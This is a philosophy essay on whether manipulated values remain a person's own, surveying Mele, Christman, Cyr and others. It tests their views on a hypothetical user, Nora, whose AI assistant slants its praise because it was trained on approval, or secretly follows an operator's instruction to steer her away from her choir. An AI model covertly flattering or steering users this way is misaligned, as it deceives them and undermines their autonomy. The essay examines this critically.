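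1. for years before the manipulation, her values ruled out even a desire to do that sort of thing;
2. she was responsible for having had such values for so long;
3. very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracts her; and
4. her new values leave her unable to bring herself to do anything else, or else she is able to, but only thanks to other implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

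Mele drops unsheddable values from this version, partly, Cyr says, because the term had caused confusion between Mele and McKenna. He also drops the word "bypassing", although he had still used it in 2016 to describe what happens to a vicious man on his good day. The condition fits Sally's case closely, which is both its strength and its weakness. Mele lists facts about her that together excuse her without explaining why they do, so it's hard to know what to think about someone to whom only half of them apply. In *Manipulated Agents*, another review of the 2019 book, Wenzel shares Mele's intuitions but says that accounts with so many added conditions remind him of legal contracts. The 2019 version is also about responsibility for an action, so the 1995 version is still more useful for deciding whether a value is someone's own.

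### Why Mele asks only for the absence of a bad history

Both versions are negative conditions. They require only that a person lack a certain kind of history, so Suzie Instant would satisfy them. A positive condition would require a person to have done something, such as form or test her values, before anyone could hold her responsible.

Mele proposes only a negative condition because of two thought experiments. In the first, Athena comes into existence by magic, with beliefs, desires and values in place and the power to drop any of them at once. If she is possible, it seems she could own her values from her first moment, since she could drop any she disliked. The second involves "minutelings". Scientists keep a cloned human body unconscious for years, then give it the complete psychology of an actual person, including false memories. This person lives for a minute at most and has to make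 a morally important decision. Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for its first decision. But every positive condition implies that nobody could be responsible for a first action, and he doesn't want his case against Frankfurt to depend on that claim.

Fischer and Ravizza defend a positive condition, that a person must own the mechanism that produces her action, such as her ordinary practical reasoning. She comes to own it by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for reactions like resentment and gratitude. She must also have based these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. This makes the condition depend on her past, since she learns such things partly from the consequences of her actions.

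Mele objects with the case of Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target for such reactions. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and this time thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers will feel that the surgery means he deserves none. This is a good objection to giving so much weight to the origin of that particular belief. It leaves open whether the origin of his kindness matters, because the surgeons did not alter his kindness.

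McKenna has suggested a much weaker positive condition: a person must have a past in which nothing like severe manipulation happened to her. For anyone who has a past, this is nearly the same as Mele's view. The two views differ only over agents without a past, such as Athena, so the difference doesn't affect Nora, who has been an agent for thirty or forty years.

Young children, whose first responsible actions Cyr used to argue against historical views, are a more serious test. McKenna has raised the possibility that it doesn't matter how such "little agents" got their first values. Mele disagrees. He imagines Mike, a little rascal to whom manipulators give the values of a nice boy called Mickey, and who then behaves kindly to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit. If the manipulators made Mickey a rascal instead, it would seem unfair to blame him for being unkind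 the next morning. Mickey had not yet been responsible for anything, but he had learned a little from what followed when he misbehaved, so he had some influence on what he was like.

Mele concedes that his 2019 condition does not cover either boy, because neither had long-standing values for which he was responsible. So he thinks a manipulated person can deserve to be let off without meeting it, which matters for anyone whose case is less extreme than Sally's.

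### Replaced values and planned lives

Mele replied to Frankfurt that Chuck helped to shape his own character, whereas Sally did nothing to shape her new one. Some philosophers suspect that this reply concedes the argument to incompatibilists. They say that if brainwashing excuses Sally, it must be because it caused her act deterministically, and then determinism would excuse everybody.

Mele tests this by adding chance to the story. He gives Sally a tiny chance of having a breakdown that leaves her new values weaker than Chuck's, and another of having a breakdown that keeps her from acting on them. Neither happens, and she kills George. Nothing determined that she would, but most people who excused her before will presumably still excuse her, so the excuse does not depend on determinism. Cyr rejects Mele's overall view but finds this part persuasive.

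Planned lives are different. In Mele's best-known example of one, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, and works out that a zygote with a particular constitution, if she places it in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She makes the zygote atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up healthy and self-controlled, and thirty years later he deliberates rationally and does exactly what she planned. The argument that Mele builds on this is simple:

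1. Ernie is not responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So in a deterministic universe no one who develops from a normal zygote is ever responsible for anything.

To support the second step, Mele imagines Bernie, who lives in another deterministic world. Bernie starts from a zygote identical to Ernie's, but one that came about in the usual way, and he does exactly what Ernie does all his life. Neither man controlled what caused his zygote, what the rest of the universe was like at the time, or the laws of nature.

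Mele advises compatibilists to reject the first step and hold that Ernie is responsible. He would like to see a good argument for this because, as Wenzel notes, he is officially agnostic about compatibilism. But he insists that whatever compatibilists decide about Ernie and Bernie does not carry over to Chuck and Sally. Diana never replaced anything in Ernie, who developed his values by living. If he struggled for a long time to become kinder, that struggle was real. Sally struggled too, but the psychologists then discarded the character she had developed.

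This is a convincing reason to keep the two kinds of case apart. But Mele's condition protects only values that someone has already formed, so it doesn't cover people whom others shaped from the beginning, and his critics might press this point. McKenna quotes Robert Kane's discussion of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. The members are very contented, but Kane thinks their wills are not their own, and many readers will agree. Yet no one erased any earlier values of theirs. A child who grew up talking every day to an AI assistant would be more like them than like Sally.

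### Keeping a value and acting on it

Mele distinguishes between developing a value autonomously, continuing to possess it autonomously, and being autonomous about its influence on what one does. A person could therefore develop a value autonomously but lack autonomy in keeping it or in how it influences their actions.

His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin to study the experience from the inside. She succeeds, but later finds that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and judges that she should get rid of the desire. By then she can't. Although she developed the desire autonomously, she no longer possesses it autonomously. Weimer points out that Mele's 1995 theory can't account for this. Alice used her own capacities to acquire the addiction, so nothing bypassed them, and on that theory she is not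 compelled* to have the desire.

Weimer therefore looks for a further condition on keeping a value. Requiring that a person always be able to drop it would be too strong, since Luther said he could do no other, and his convictions were presumably still his own. In an earlier paper, Mele had proposed that the person must either be able to drop the value or not rationally judge it best to do so. Weimer thinks this is too weak, and describes a second addict who has exceptional willpower and access to a good clinic, so she would succeed if she ever decided to stop. She passes Mele's test, but she is as stuck as Alice because the drug has destroyed her ability to think about whether to stop.

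Weimer's own condition, which he builds partly from a proposal by Richard Arneson, requires a person to be disposed and able to review the value rationally if disturbing or unexpected evidence calls for it, and able to shed the value if she then judges that best. She needn't keep questioning herself, and may live on "auto pilot" for years. What counts as a reason for review depends on her past. Luther could dismiss an argument for indulgences that he had already considered and rejected, but a less learned reformer hearing it for the first time might have to reconsider.

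The condition adds to a historical account but cannot replace one. Weimer allows that a brainwashed person might satisfy it, and the philosopher Beth probably would.

Acting on a value raises a separate problem, which Mele illustrates with King George. George wants above all to do what is best for his kingdom, but he knows about it only through advisers who want to enrich themselves at the people's expense. They feed him whatever false information will lead him to pass the laws they want. Mele concludes that George does not rule autonomously, because no plan he could make would give him a better than chance prospect of helping his people. Weimer thinks this confuses governing oneself with succeeding. A fourteenth-century alchemist had no real prospect of turning lead into gold, but he could still choose his goal, study what was available and conduct his experiments as he thought best. The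 alchemist is a good counterexample to Mele's test, but he doesn't seem much like George, because nobody was feeding him false information to control what he did.

### Applying the condition to Nora

In history A, the assistant was open with Nora and she made up her own mind, so nothing bypassed her capacities. Even if she could not now stop loving her projects, that would not make her love for them less autonomous.

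Under Mele's condition, the answer would also be clear if the operator could do to Nora what the dean did to Beth. The answer would be the opposite if Nora had asked for the change. Suppose that a year ago she had told the assistant to get her out of the choir by any means, including flattery, because she had a book to finish. The flattery might well have bypassed her judgment, but she would have arranged it herself. Merely signing up to use an assistant does not count as arranging to be flattered in this way.

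History C is harder to judge. It meets almost none of the clauses of the 2019 condition. Nora's old values did not rule out wanting an evening alone, the change took months, and she could presumably go back to the choir because she still has some of the feelings that once made her go. But Mike does not meet the condition either, and Mele excuses him, so failing to meet it does not show that Nora's new values are her own.

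How the 1995 condition applies to Nora depends on whether the steering bypassed her capacities for control. In one sense it plainly did not, because she read each remark, thought about it and no doubt sometimes disagreed. She also kept most of her old values and could have used them to resist, whereas Sally's psychologists worked while Sally was asleep and left none of hers in place. McKenna's arguments concern "global" manipulation, which alters a large part of someone's psychology at once, and Nora's manipulation was much more limited.

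Yet Mele's list of capacities includes identifying with values on the basis of *informed* reflection, and in history C the assistant held back much of the information she needed for that. She cared about her friends, but the assistant did little to help her see how leaving the choir would affect those friendships. She also could not discount its advice as she would a salesman's, because she did not know it had anything to sell. If giving a person a slanted selection of information to reason about counts as bypassing her judgment, the first clause applies to her. Mele's brainwashing stories do not settle this, since they contain no conversation.

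Even then she might not be compelled*. If she could arrange to sing again for a month, and doing so would revive her old enthusiasm, her new values are not practically unsheddable. She may also have had earlier attitudes that supported them, such as a long-standing pleasure in finishing things. This point is stronger in history B, where the assistant praised her projects because she already talked about them most. The result in B was unintended, but so is the change in the Bermuda Triangle case, so for Mele B could be nearly as bad as C.

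She is only partly in King George's position. In history C her adviser serves its operator's agenda, but she can also ring a friend, or go to a concert and see how she feels. So, at least while she still has friends to ring, she is not cut off from the truth about her own life.

Weimer's condition gives the friends something more definite to look for. Suppose one of them tells Nora that she has become hard to reach and that people miss her. In history A she has already considered this and can fairly say that she knows. In history C it may be news to her, and if she brushed it aside without a thought, that would be a sign that she no longer controls the value. The most disturbing evidence is the operator's instruction. Weimer requires only that she be ready to review her values if such evidence becomes available, so while the operator hides it she can meet that requirement without ever having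 to review them. We can't work out from either his condition or Mele's what she would decide if she saw the instruction.

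## Christman's test of whether a person would disown how a value arose

John Christman agrees with Mele that it matters how Nora came to prize solitary work. But while Mele disqualifies a value that arose in the wrong way, whatever its owner thinks of how it arose, Christman asks what Nora would think if she knew. His 1991 example is a woman who returns from a religious cult reciting its creed, with little left of her former self. Jennings (1996), in a thesis called *The Concept of Autonomy*, explains the example by pointing out that many people hold odd religious beliefs autonomously, so what troubles us about the convert is how she acquired hers.

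### The conditions of 1991

Christman set out the test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

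A person resists a process if she is moved to counteract it. Few people watch their own tastes form, so the test usually depends on what a person would have done if she had been watching. Christman (1991) explains in a companion paper, *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, that she must judge the process, not the result. A man's love for a woman is autonomous if he has no objection to how he came to feel it, even if he would once have been appalled at the idea of loving her. The test can give odd results. When Christman is sleepy but would rather go on working, he concludes that his desire to sleep is not autonomous.

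The factors that inhibit self-reflection include drugs, emotional stress and anything else known to cloud a person's ability to reflect. Christman makes an exception for people who choose such an influence with a clear head, like a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit.

Minimal rationality rules out only manifest inconsistencies, meaning contradictions that a person could easily bring to mind. The person's beliefs need not be true or even well supported. According to Jennings, Christman feared that a stricter standard would equate governing oneself with being smart, and would let rulers override people's wishes in the name of their more rational selves. So Nora can be quite wrong about why the assistant praised her and still reflect rationally.

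Christman also had to avoid the regress that troubled Frankfurt. He replies that if a person was minimally rational and nothing inhibited her reflection, her verdict on how a value arose stands without a second verdict to support it. This stops the regress, but it means the list of factors that inhibit reflection must include every influence that could corrupt her verdict.

### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

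In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) objected that these conditions cover only how a desire developed. Alice, the addiction specialist, meets them because she was clear-headed when she wanted to develop her craving. As Weimer reads the 1991 view, the craving then counts as autonomous for as long as she has it, even once she wants to be rid of it. The rationality condition was similarly limited, applying only to reflection on the past. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present, which Mele called a step in a promising direction.

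Christman and Mele also disagreed about inner conflict. Christman had argued that an irresistible desire does not by itself make anyone unfree. A sprinter who can't help lunging forward at the gun is doing what she trained to do. In his view, she would be unfree only if her urge to run overcame another desire to stop. Mele imagines that a shout from the crowd gives her a weak, fleeting desire to stay where she is. Spectators have tried this before, and she has a policy of ignoring it. She runs, and nothing seems wrong with her autonomy. It might be different if she judged it best not to run and could not stop herself. Mele's view is more plausible here, and it means that occasionally missing the choir would not count against Nora's autonomy.

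Christman replied the same year in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). He extended the test beyond desires to values, character traits and other psychological states, so it now covers something like Nora's devotion to her projects. He conceded less on motivational defects, which he thought had more to do with positive freedom, meaning the power to put one's desires to good effect. He also named two problems he had not solved. Irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would do in an imagined situation, and a person's opinion of a trait can differ sharply from their opinion of how they got it. For example, he wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher had used on him.

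The piano example is a problem for the 1991 test. A pupil fails the test if she would have quit those lessons given the chance, yet thirty years later her love of the piano may be as much her own as anything else about her.

### From accepting the process to living with the result

Christman later rewrote the test so that the pianist passes. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* he concedes that requiring a person to accept the process itself had its limitations. The revised test concerns her attitude to the trait, given how it arose. Someone can think that his upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the way he turned out. Christman contrasts this with a revolutionary who uncovers a suppressed memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and learns that this is the only reason she is so devoted to her cause. If the discovery would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy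 is in question.

He does not require her to endorse the trait, either, because he thinks wholehearted approval is too much to expect. Everyone has some inner conflict, and "ironic acceptance" of it may even be healthy. He also has a political reason, which is that he wants the values of autonomous citizens to count in public decisions, and if most people could not meet the standard for autonomy, their values would not count. Like Vice, though, he thinks Dworkin's later requirement of a mere capacity to reflect is too weak, because a person might never use the capacity.

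Christman's middle position is non-alienation. On his account, an alienated person feels bad about a trait and feels constricted by it, as though by an external force, and the trait motivates her only weakly or in conflict with other things. She also makes a kind of judgment against the trait, in that she wants to reject it, change it as far as she can and resist its effects. Mild regret is not alienation, and neither is wishing she had acquired the trait some other way.

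The fullest version is in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, whose conditions Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*. They apply to a person's basic organising values and commitments. She is autonomous with respect to one of these if:

1. she is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of it, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities;
2. she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
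3. she would not be alienated from it if she engaged in sustained critical reflection on it, over a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it; and
4. no factors that distort reflection constrain the reflection we are imagining.

Being alienated now means feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life, one that fits who she is over time. Christman adds that if she is alienated from a trait and can't get rid of it, she is not autonomous with respect to it. Alice is therefore not autonomous with respect to her craving, because she repudiates it now, however much she once wanted it.

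Quante objects that Christman never says how bad alienation has to be. Sometimes only "deep" alienation seems to count, and Christman describes a person in that state as unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. A test that only such people fail is very easy to pass. But if any failure to approve wholeheartedly counted as alienation, the test would be as demanding as the one Christman rejected. Quante points out that a person can also fall between these extremes, by approving of a trait with reservations, disliking it moderately, thinking it unimportant or suspending judgment. The objection seems right, and it matters for Nora because her reaction to bad news about the assistant might well be one of these.

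### Running the test on history B

Nora did not resist the slanted praise in history B, but she was not attending to it either. She read the replies one at a time, and each may have been reasonable. The slant was in what the assistant praised over several hundred of them. Whether she meets the 1991 conditions therefore depends on what she would have done if she had noticed the pattern. The natural reading is that this refers to the Nora of a year ago, who arranged her week around the choir. If someone had told that Nora that the assistant would keep encouraging whatever she talked about longest, she would probably have discounted its praise or asked for less of it, in which case she fails the conditions. The answer becomes less clear as the months go by, because the Nora who would be noticing the pattern by summer already cares less about singing.

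In the companion paper, Christman also required that the person have been in a position to reflect on the process, with a "relevantly full description" of it available to her. Nobody gave Nora such a description, and if she couldn't have got one by asking, she fails this version of the test. We don't have to guess what she would have done to reach that conclusion.

The 2009 conditions concern Nora as she is now. She is competent and can reflect critically, and a value that fills most of her evenings is surely a basic organising one. The remaining step is to imagine her reflecting at length on an adequate description of what happened.

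The complete log of her conversations would contain everything she and the assistant wrote, but she could hardly hold thousands of messages in mind at once, and the log would not show her what the assistant might have written instead. She would need comparisons, such as a count showing that the assistant had replied warmly to nine in ten of her messages about projects and two in ten about the choir. She would also need to know that training on approval had produced this difference, and roughly what a differently trained assistant would have told her when she first thought of leaving, which nobody could tell her with much precision. Nobody knows how much of her change of heart the praise explains either, since she already liked her projects.

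In 1991, Christman allowed any level of description of how a value arose, provided that the person could consider it and that it was not patently inconsistent with a verifiably true description at some deeper level. "I changed my mind while talking things over with an AI" meets this standard, but it can't distinguish Nora's three histories because it is true in all of them. Christman later implies a stricter standard when he writes that a person is not autonomous if "some aspect" of how she developed a trait would, if known, cause her to disavow it. On this standard, a description is inadequate if it leaves out a fact that would change her verdict.

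The stricter standard seems right, but it is awkward to apply, because we can't be sure which facts would change her verdict until she has heard them. A lurid selection of true facts might also make her disavow her projects when the remaining facts would have reassured her. The standard is easier to apply to History C, because the operator's secret instruction is short and any description that left it out would plainly be inadequate.

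No one is well placed to supply the whole description in B. The developer knows about the training but wants to keep Nora as a customer. Her friends remember how she used to talk about the choir but would like her back in it. The assistant could summarise the log, but its training to please users would also favour a summary she enjoys reading, and it may have little information about how that training worked. The best description would probably combine independently checked figures from the developer with what her friends remember.

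Nora's reflection also has to take place under a variety of conditions. This requirement seems to answer the worry from 1993 that an accident of the imagined situation might decide the result, such as Nora being tired or having just quarrelled with a friend. Ten conversations with the same assistant, at home, on the train and on holiday, should count as one condition, because only her surroundings change, not the influence she is supposed to be assessing. Leaving that condition out would be unfair, since talking to the assistant is now part of how she thinks, and her friends from the choir are not neutral company either. But she would also need to reach much the same verdict when she reflected alone, with people who knew her before, and after some weeks without the assistant.

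Her verdict would probably be mixed. She might be annoyed to learn that what she took for insight into her character was partly a by-product of training, and still like her evenings as much as before. The pianist feels that way about her lessons. Or she might not know what to think for a while. She would fail the test only if she came to feel that her projects were foreign to her and could no longer fit them into an acceptable story of her life. That seems unlikely, since the assistant built on an interest she already had, so she probably passes. The 1991 and 2009 conditions may well therefore give opposite answers about the same history.

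### When the influence has also shaped her standards

The answers differ because one version of Christman's test relies on the earlier Nora's judgement and the other on the present Nora's. The present Nora has spent a year with an assistant that always showed more interest in her finished work than in her friends. She may have come to think that friends who complain are demanding, and that anything that gets her working is good for her. If so, she could feel grateful when she sees the nine-in-ten and two-in-ten figures.

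Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* illustrates the same difficulty with the example of Meredith, who decides to have breast implants after her older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. She might feel alienated from this desire if she learned that it came from patriarchal norms of beauty. But if she has absorbed those norms thoroughly enough, she may also approve of the upbringing that taught them to her.

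The problem also affects Mele's philosophers, Ann and Beth. Weimer argues that Christman's test will have trouble telling psychological twins apart, because a person's present psychology determines how she would respond in the imagined reflection. He therefore classes Christman's later view as counterfactual rather than strictly historical. The test does give Beth something extra to consider, since only she would learn about the dean and the brainwashers. She might be furious with the dean, but because she now values philosophy above everything else, she could also think he had done her a great service, in which case she would pass the test.

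Christman saw this danger early, in *Autonomy and Personal History*, where he criticised a similar proposal by Robert Young. Young held that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman argued that conditioning might be strong enough to control what she identifies with even then. He also rejected the idea that a desire is autonomous if it fits with the rest of a person's life, because brainwashers could make her whole life coherent.

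Killmister nonetheless thinks the usual criticism of Christman is misguided. If indoctrination gave someone only one set of her norms, she can examine them in light of her other values, and they become authentic for her if she reconciles the two. If indoctrination gave her all her values, those values now make up her self. A critic who insists that they aren't really hers would have to believe in a true self that existed before society influenced it, and most of these critics don't.

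This is a fairly good defence in Nora's case, because she still cares about her friends and can use that to criticise her new way of life. But a critic can doubt her endorsement without believing in a self that society never touched, since the earlier Nora, with decades of experience, would probably have objected. Still, her objection wouldn't settle the matter. People who have children or lose their faith often end up with standards that their younger selves would have disliked, and this alone doesn't make the new standards any less their own.

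Taking the standards from outside Nora's psychology does not help either. Quante notes that an observer who imagines a person's reflection must use either that person's standards or general ones. If he uses the person's, she may not be alienated even when alienation would be fitting. If he uses general standards, the result no longer depends on her personality and life, and that dependence was what made Christman's approach attractive.

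### Whether the bar on distorted reflection is circular

Christman's answer is to require that nothing distort the reflection. He says this excludes factors that "guarantee" a particular result when a person appraises herself. His examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps someone from considering other ideas, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions.

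The structuralist's charge of circularity applies here. If distorted reflection means reflection by standards that aren't really a person's own, we need to know which standards are hers, and the test was supposed to help us with that. Christman (2009) tries to avoid this by excluding only conditions that "we independently know" to prevent minimal self-understanding. This works for drugs, because a psychologist doesn't need a theory of autonomy to show that a drugged person loses her train of thought.

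But the bar then excludes very little. In 1991 Christman was confident that a woman like the contented housewife was unfree, because her upbringing had not let her consider reasonable alternatives. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, writes of factors that effectively prevent any reflection, and finds it unclear whether the oppressed people philosophers usually imagine are in that condition. Nora certainly isn't, since she can concentrate, raise questions and ring a friend. The bar therefore does not disqualify her.

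Christman could widen the bar to cover manipulation, which he does mention. Killmister complains that he never explains what counts as manipulation, so we don't know what further facts about Meredith to look for. Any explanation that relies on a distinction between respecting and subverting a person's own judgment would make the account circular again. Killmister also finds it hard to reconcile an objective bar with Christman's claim that, for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. This complaint is less serious, because the 1991 conditions already make an exception for people who were thinking clearly when they chose an influence that clouds their thinking. The exception doesn't apply to Nora in history B, because she chose to use an assistant but didn't choose for it to be slanted.

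We may be able to use the word "guarantee" without circularity by asking whether Nora's verdict depends at all on what she learns about her history. If she would approve of her new life just as readily after hearing about history C, or that a sect had written the assistant's replies, then reflecting on the history does not affect her verdict. We can find this out without first deciding which of her standards are authentic. But a verdict that stays the same whatever she learns isn't proof of distortion. Someone who learned as a child to oppose slavery would go on opposing it whatever she discovered about her teachers, because she has good reasons that don't depend on them. Nora may also have good reasons, such as the pleasure of finishing things, and we would have to hear them.

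Nora's judgments about other people offer a further check. Suppose her niece wanted to give up the violin after months with a tutor who praised her only for mathematics, and Nora thought the tutor had treated the girl badly. If Nora excuses the assistant for doing the same thing to her and can't explain the difference, she holds a contradiction that she could easily bring to mind, which minimal rationality already rules out. This check uses only her own standards. It would fail if the assistant had also changed her views about influence in general, but nothing in history B suggests that it did.

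Even with these checks, somebody else has to do the reflecting that Nora has not done. A reviewer of the 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that other people could then decide for her whether she is autonomous, which fits badly with Christman's insistence that people speak for themselves. The reviewer would require at least some actual reflection. Christman has a partial answer. He argues that a person's right to speak for herself in politics does not depend on her knowing what really moves her, so Nora would keep that right even if she failed the test. But her friends also want to know whether her endorsement gives them a reason to help her stay away from the choir. To find out, they would do better to show her the description and listen to what she says than to guess.

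Quante proposes that we presume people are autonomous and test this only when someone has a sufficient reason to doubt it. This seems a sensible way to treat a friend, and it would spare most people an inquiry into why they value what they do. Training that made the assistant praise one part of Nora's life and neglect another would be a sufficient reason to look further. But her friends don't know about the training, so they will keep presuming that she is autonomous unless the developer tells them.

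## Which kinds of influence count against an endorsement

Parents, teachers and friends shape everyone, and neither Mele nor Christman thinks this makes a person's values any less her own. A historical account therefore has to specify which influences count against an endorsement. Philosophers disagree about how much a bad history reduces autonomy, whether another agent must have caused it, whether anyone must have intended the result, and whether an influence that works slowly and by giving reasons can count against an endorsement.

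### Does history remove ownership or only reduce it?

On Frankfurt's view, Beth the brainwashed philosopher is as responsible for her long hours as Ann is for hers, while on Mele's view Beth isn't responsible for them at all. In *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, Cyr takes a position between the two, which he calls history-sensitive structuralism. A person's history can't by itself cancel her responsibility for an action, he holds, but it can make her less responsible for it. On this view, if Beth stays late one evening to review a manuscript for a journal, she is responsible for doing so, though less than Ann would be.

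Cyr's argument from constitutive luck, which compares Beth to a child performing its first responsible action, works only if the two do not differ in any relevant way. He supports this by comparing two small boys, Tony and Anton. Tony performs his first responsible action when he is kind to his sister. Anton does the same and is exactly like Tony, except that someone has just manipulated him into having Tony's values. Mele replies that Tony, like Mickey, had at least some control over his values, although not enough to be responsible for them. In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr finds it intuitive that Anton is responsible too, since neither boy is responsible for his character. He suspects that historicists will report a different intuition, and neither side seems able to persuade the other with this example.

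A historicist might also say that Beth, unlike a child, lost a character she had helped form. Cyr answers with ordinary conversions that Arpaly describes. Party-goers turn into hard workers because of age or "the drying up of hormones". Some people begin to value parenthood the moment a child they hadn't wanted is born. Others find or lose religion after extreme loneliness and pain. These people had helped form their old values and had no say in the change, yet we still hold them responsible.

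The other half of Cyr's view explains why Beth is less responsible than Ann. He thinks responsibility depends partly on control, which comes in degrees. An expert archer has more control than a beginner over where the arrow lands, and a well-rested person has more control than a tired one over whether she decides to eat a cookie. The more a person's character is a matter of luck, the less control she has over the actions that come from it. She can reduce that luck over time by reflecting on, refining and endorsing her values. Beth had done this for years, but the brainwashing made her character roughly as much a matter of luck as a young child's.

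The best argument for degrees of responsibility is that influence comes in degrees. In one of Mele's cases, Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. He has a couple of moderate urges a day and gives in on about one day in ten. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him one more urge of the same strength, and he gives in to it. Mele thinks Carl is probably still responsible. Cyr imagines a series of stronger and stronger messages, ending with one that does to Carl what the brainwashers did to Beth. If responsibility were all or nothing, it would have to vanish between one message and the next, and it is easier to believe that it declines gradually. Cyr allows that Mele could add degrees to his own view, so the series counts against a sharp cutoff, not against historicism.

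The discussion so far concerns responsibility, not autonomy. Cyr agrees with Arpaly that the brainwashing violates Beth's autonomy, whatever it does to her responsibility. Fischer thinks autonomy demands more than responsibility does. According to *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024), he has suggested that our intuitions about manipulated people track their autonomy. So someone could accept everything Cyr writes about responsibility and still think that Beth's new values are not her own.

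Even so, it seems to make sense to treat the authority of an endorsement as a matter of degree. Reasons can be stronger or weaker, so Nora's friends could give some weight to what she says she values, but less than if she had come to value it in a better way. Her right not to be overruled doesn't vary like this, because all competent adults have it equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that autonomy can be relative to one trait or value, so Nora can be a fully autonomous adult whose devotion to solitary work is only partly her own.

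On this view, her projects should also become more her own the longer she lives with them and thinks about them. That is plausible if she reflects on walks or with friends, but reflecting with the assistant in history B or C may add little, because the assistant keeps favouring the same side.

If ownership is measured by control, some good changes count against it as much as brainwashing does. Cyr accepts this for a cruel man who suddenly "sees the light" and does a good deed, and thinks he deserves much less credit than someone who had worked on his character. That may be right about credit, but a woman who begins to value being a mother when her child is born has no more control over this change than Beth had over her new love of philosophy. Yet even in the first week, her friends would hardly think that her devotion was only slightly hers. The baby's needs give them a reason to help in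 any case, but a party-goer who settles down at thirty raises the same problem without a baby. So lack of control can't be all that is wrong with Beth's history.

### Does someone have to be behind the change?

Nobody gave the mother her new values, whereas the dean arranged for Beth to have hers. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses manipulator-focused views, which rest on this difference. The best case for these views is Ernie, whose actions the goddess Diana planned when he was a zygote. Many people feel that he is less responsible than Bernie, who had an ordinary origin. Bypassing can't explain that feeling, because Diana finished her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass. A manipulator-focused view can, because Diana planned what Ernie did and nobody planned what Bernie did.

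Gideon Yaffe's version concerns more realistic manipulators. He imagines a child kept in a dark room from an early age so that he will grow up docile and pose no threat to a monarch. Another child grows up in the same conditions through misfortune. If the unlucky child starts to become rebellious, nothing stops him. If the captive does, his captor tries to correct him, so "fewer lives are available" to him. De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator "online" if he watches his victim after the first intervention, is ready to intervene again, and could succeed. The assistant in history C fits this description unusually well. It talks to Nora most evenings, would notice if she mentioned missing the choir, and has an instruction to steer her away.

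But manipulation can count against an endorsement even after the manipulator stops watching. If Beth's brainwashers had died on the way home, her love of philosophy would be no more her own than if they had lived.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias avoid this problem by asking where an action has its causal source. They start from the idea that one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving the usual background alone, would reliably change the second. They then compare causes in two ways:

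1. With the background fixed, how wide a range of changes to the cause would predict the effect?
2. Across how wide a range of changes to the background does the connection hold?

Shooting a person in the heart meets the second test better than shooting him in the leg, because medical help would more easily save him from a leg wound. The causal source of an action is the earlier cause most strongly connected to it in this way. A person is fully responsible only if that source lies in her own psychology, and the source of Ernie's action lies outside his. If his sister had texted him just after he decided to act, saying she had landed on Mars, he might have been so proud that he forgot what he was about to do. His decision would then not have predicted his action. Diana would have foreseen the text and built a different zygote, so her decision predicts what he does better than his own does.

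We can extend this test from Ernie's action to the change in Nora's values. Suppose a friend had taken her to a wonderful concert in March. If the assistant would have worked harder until she lost interest again, the operator's instruction predicts where she ended up better than her own inclinations do. If one good concert would have undone months of steering, Nora is still the source of her values, even in history C. The answer depends on how powerful the steering was, and we can't infer that from the fact that someone intended it.

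Robyn Repko Waller makes a simpler proposal, that a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if somebody else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the person had arranged for the other to intend it. This covers too much, because Carl would be less responsible for eating a chocolate bar if a friend had successfully suggested it. It also covers too little. De Marco and Cyr describe a Sally whose manipulators want her to kill George, as in Mele's story, but who also kills another neighbour because he has seen her disposing of the body. Nobody else intended the second murder, yet anyone who excuses her for the first will surely excuse her for the second. Similarly, if Nora's taste for solitude led her to stop visiting her sister, which the operator never wanted, it would be strange to call this change more her own than leaving the choir.

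The main objection to manipulator-focused views is that natural forces can have the same effect as manipulation, as in Mele's Bermuda Triangle case. In De Marco and Cyr's example, an electromagnetic storm changes Natalie overnight just as the psychologists changed Sally, and Natalie then kills her neighbour. Manipulator-focused views give no reason to excuse her, since there is no manipulator, but most people who excuse Sally will want to excuse Natalie too. Some defenders of these views are content to hold Natalie responsible. Xiaofei Liu even argues that such cases support these views, but De Marco replies that the cases give someone who cares about bypassing no reason to switch to them.

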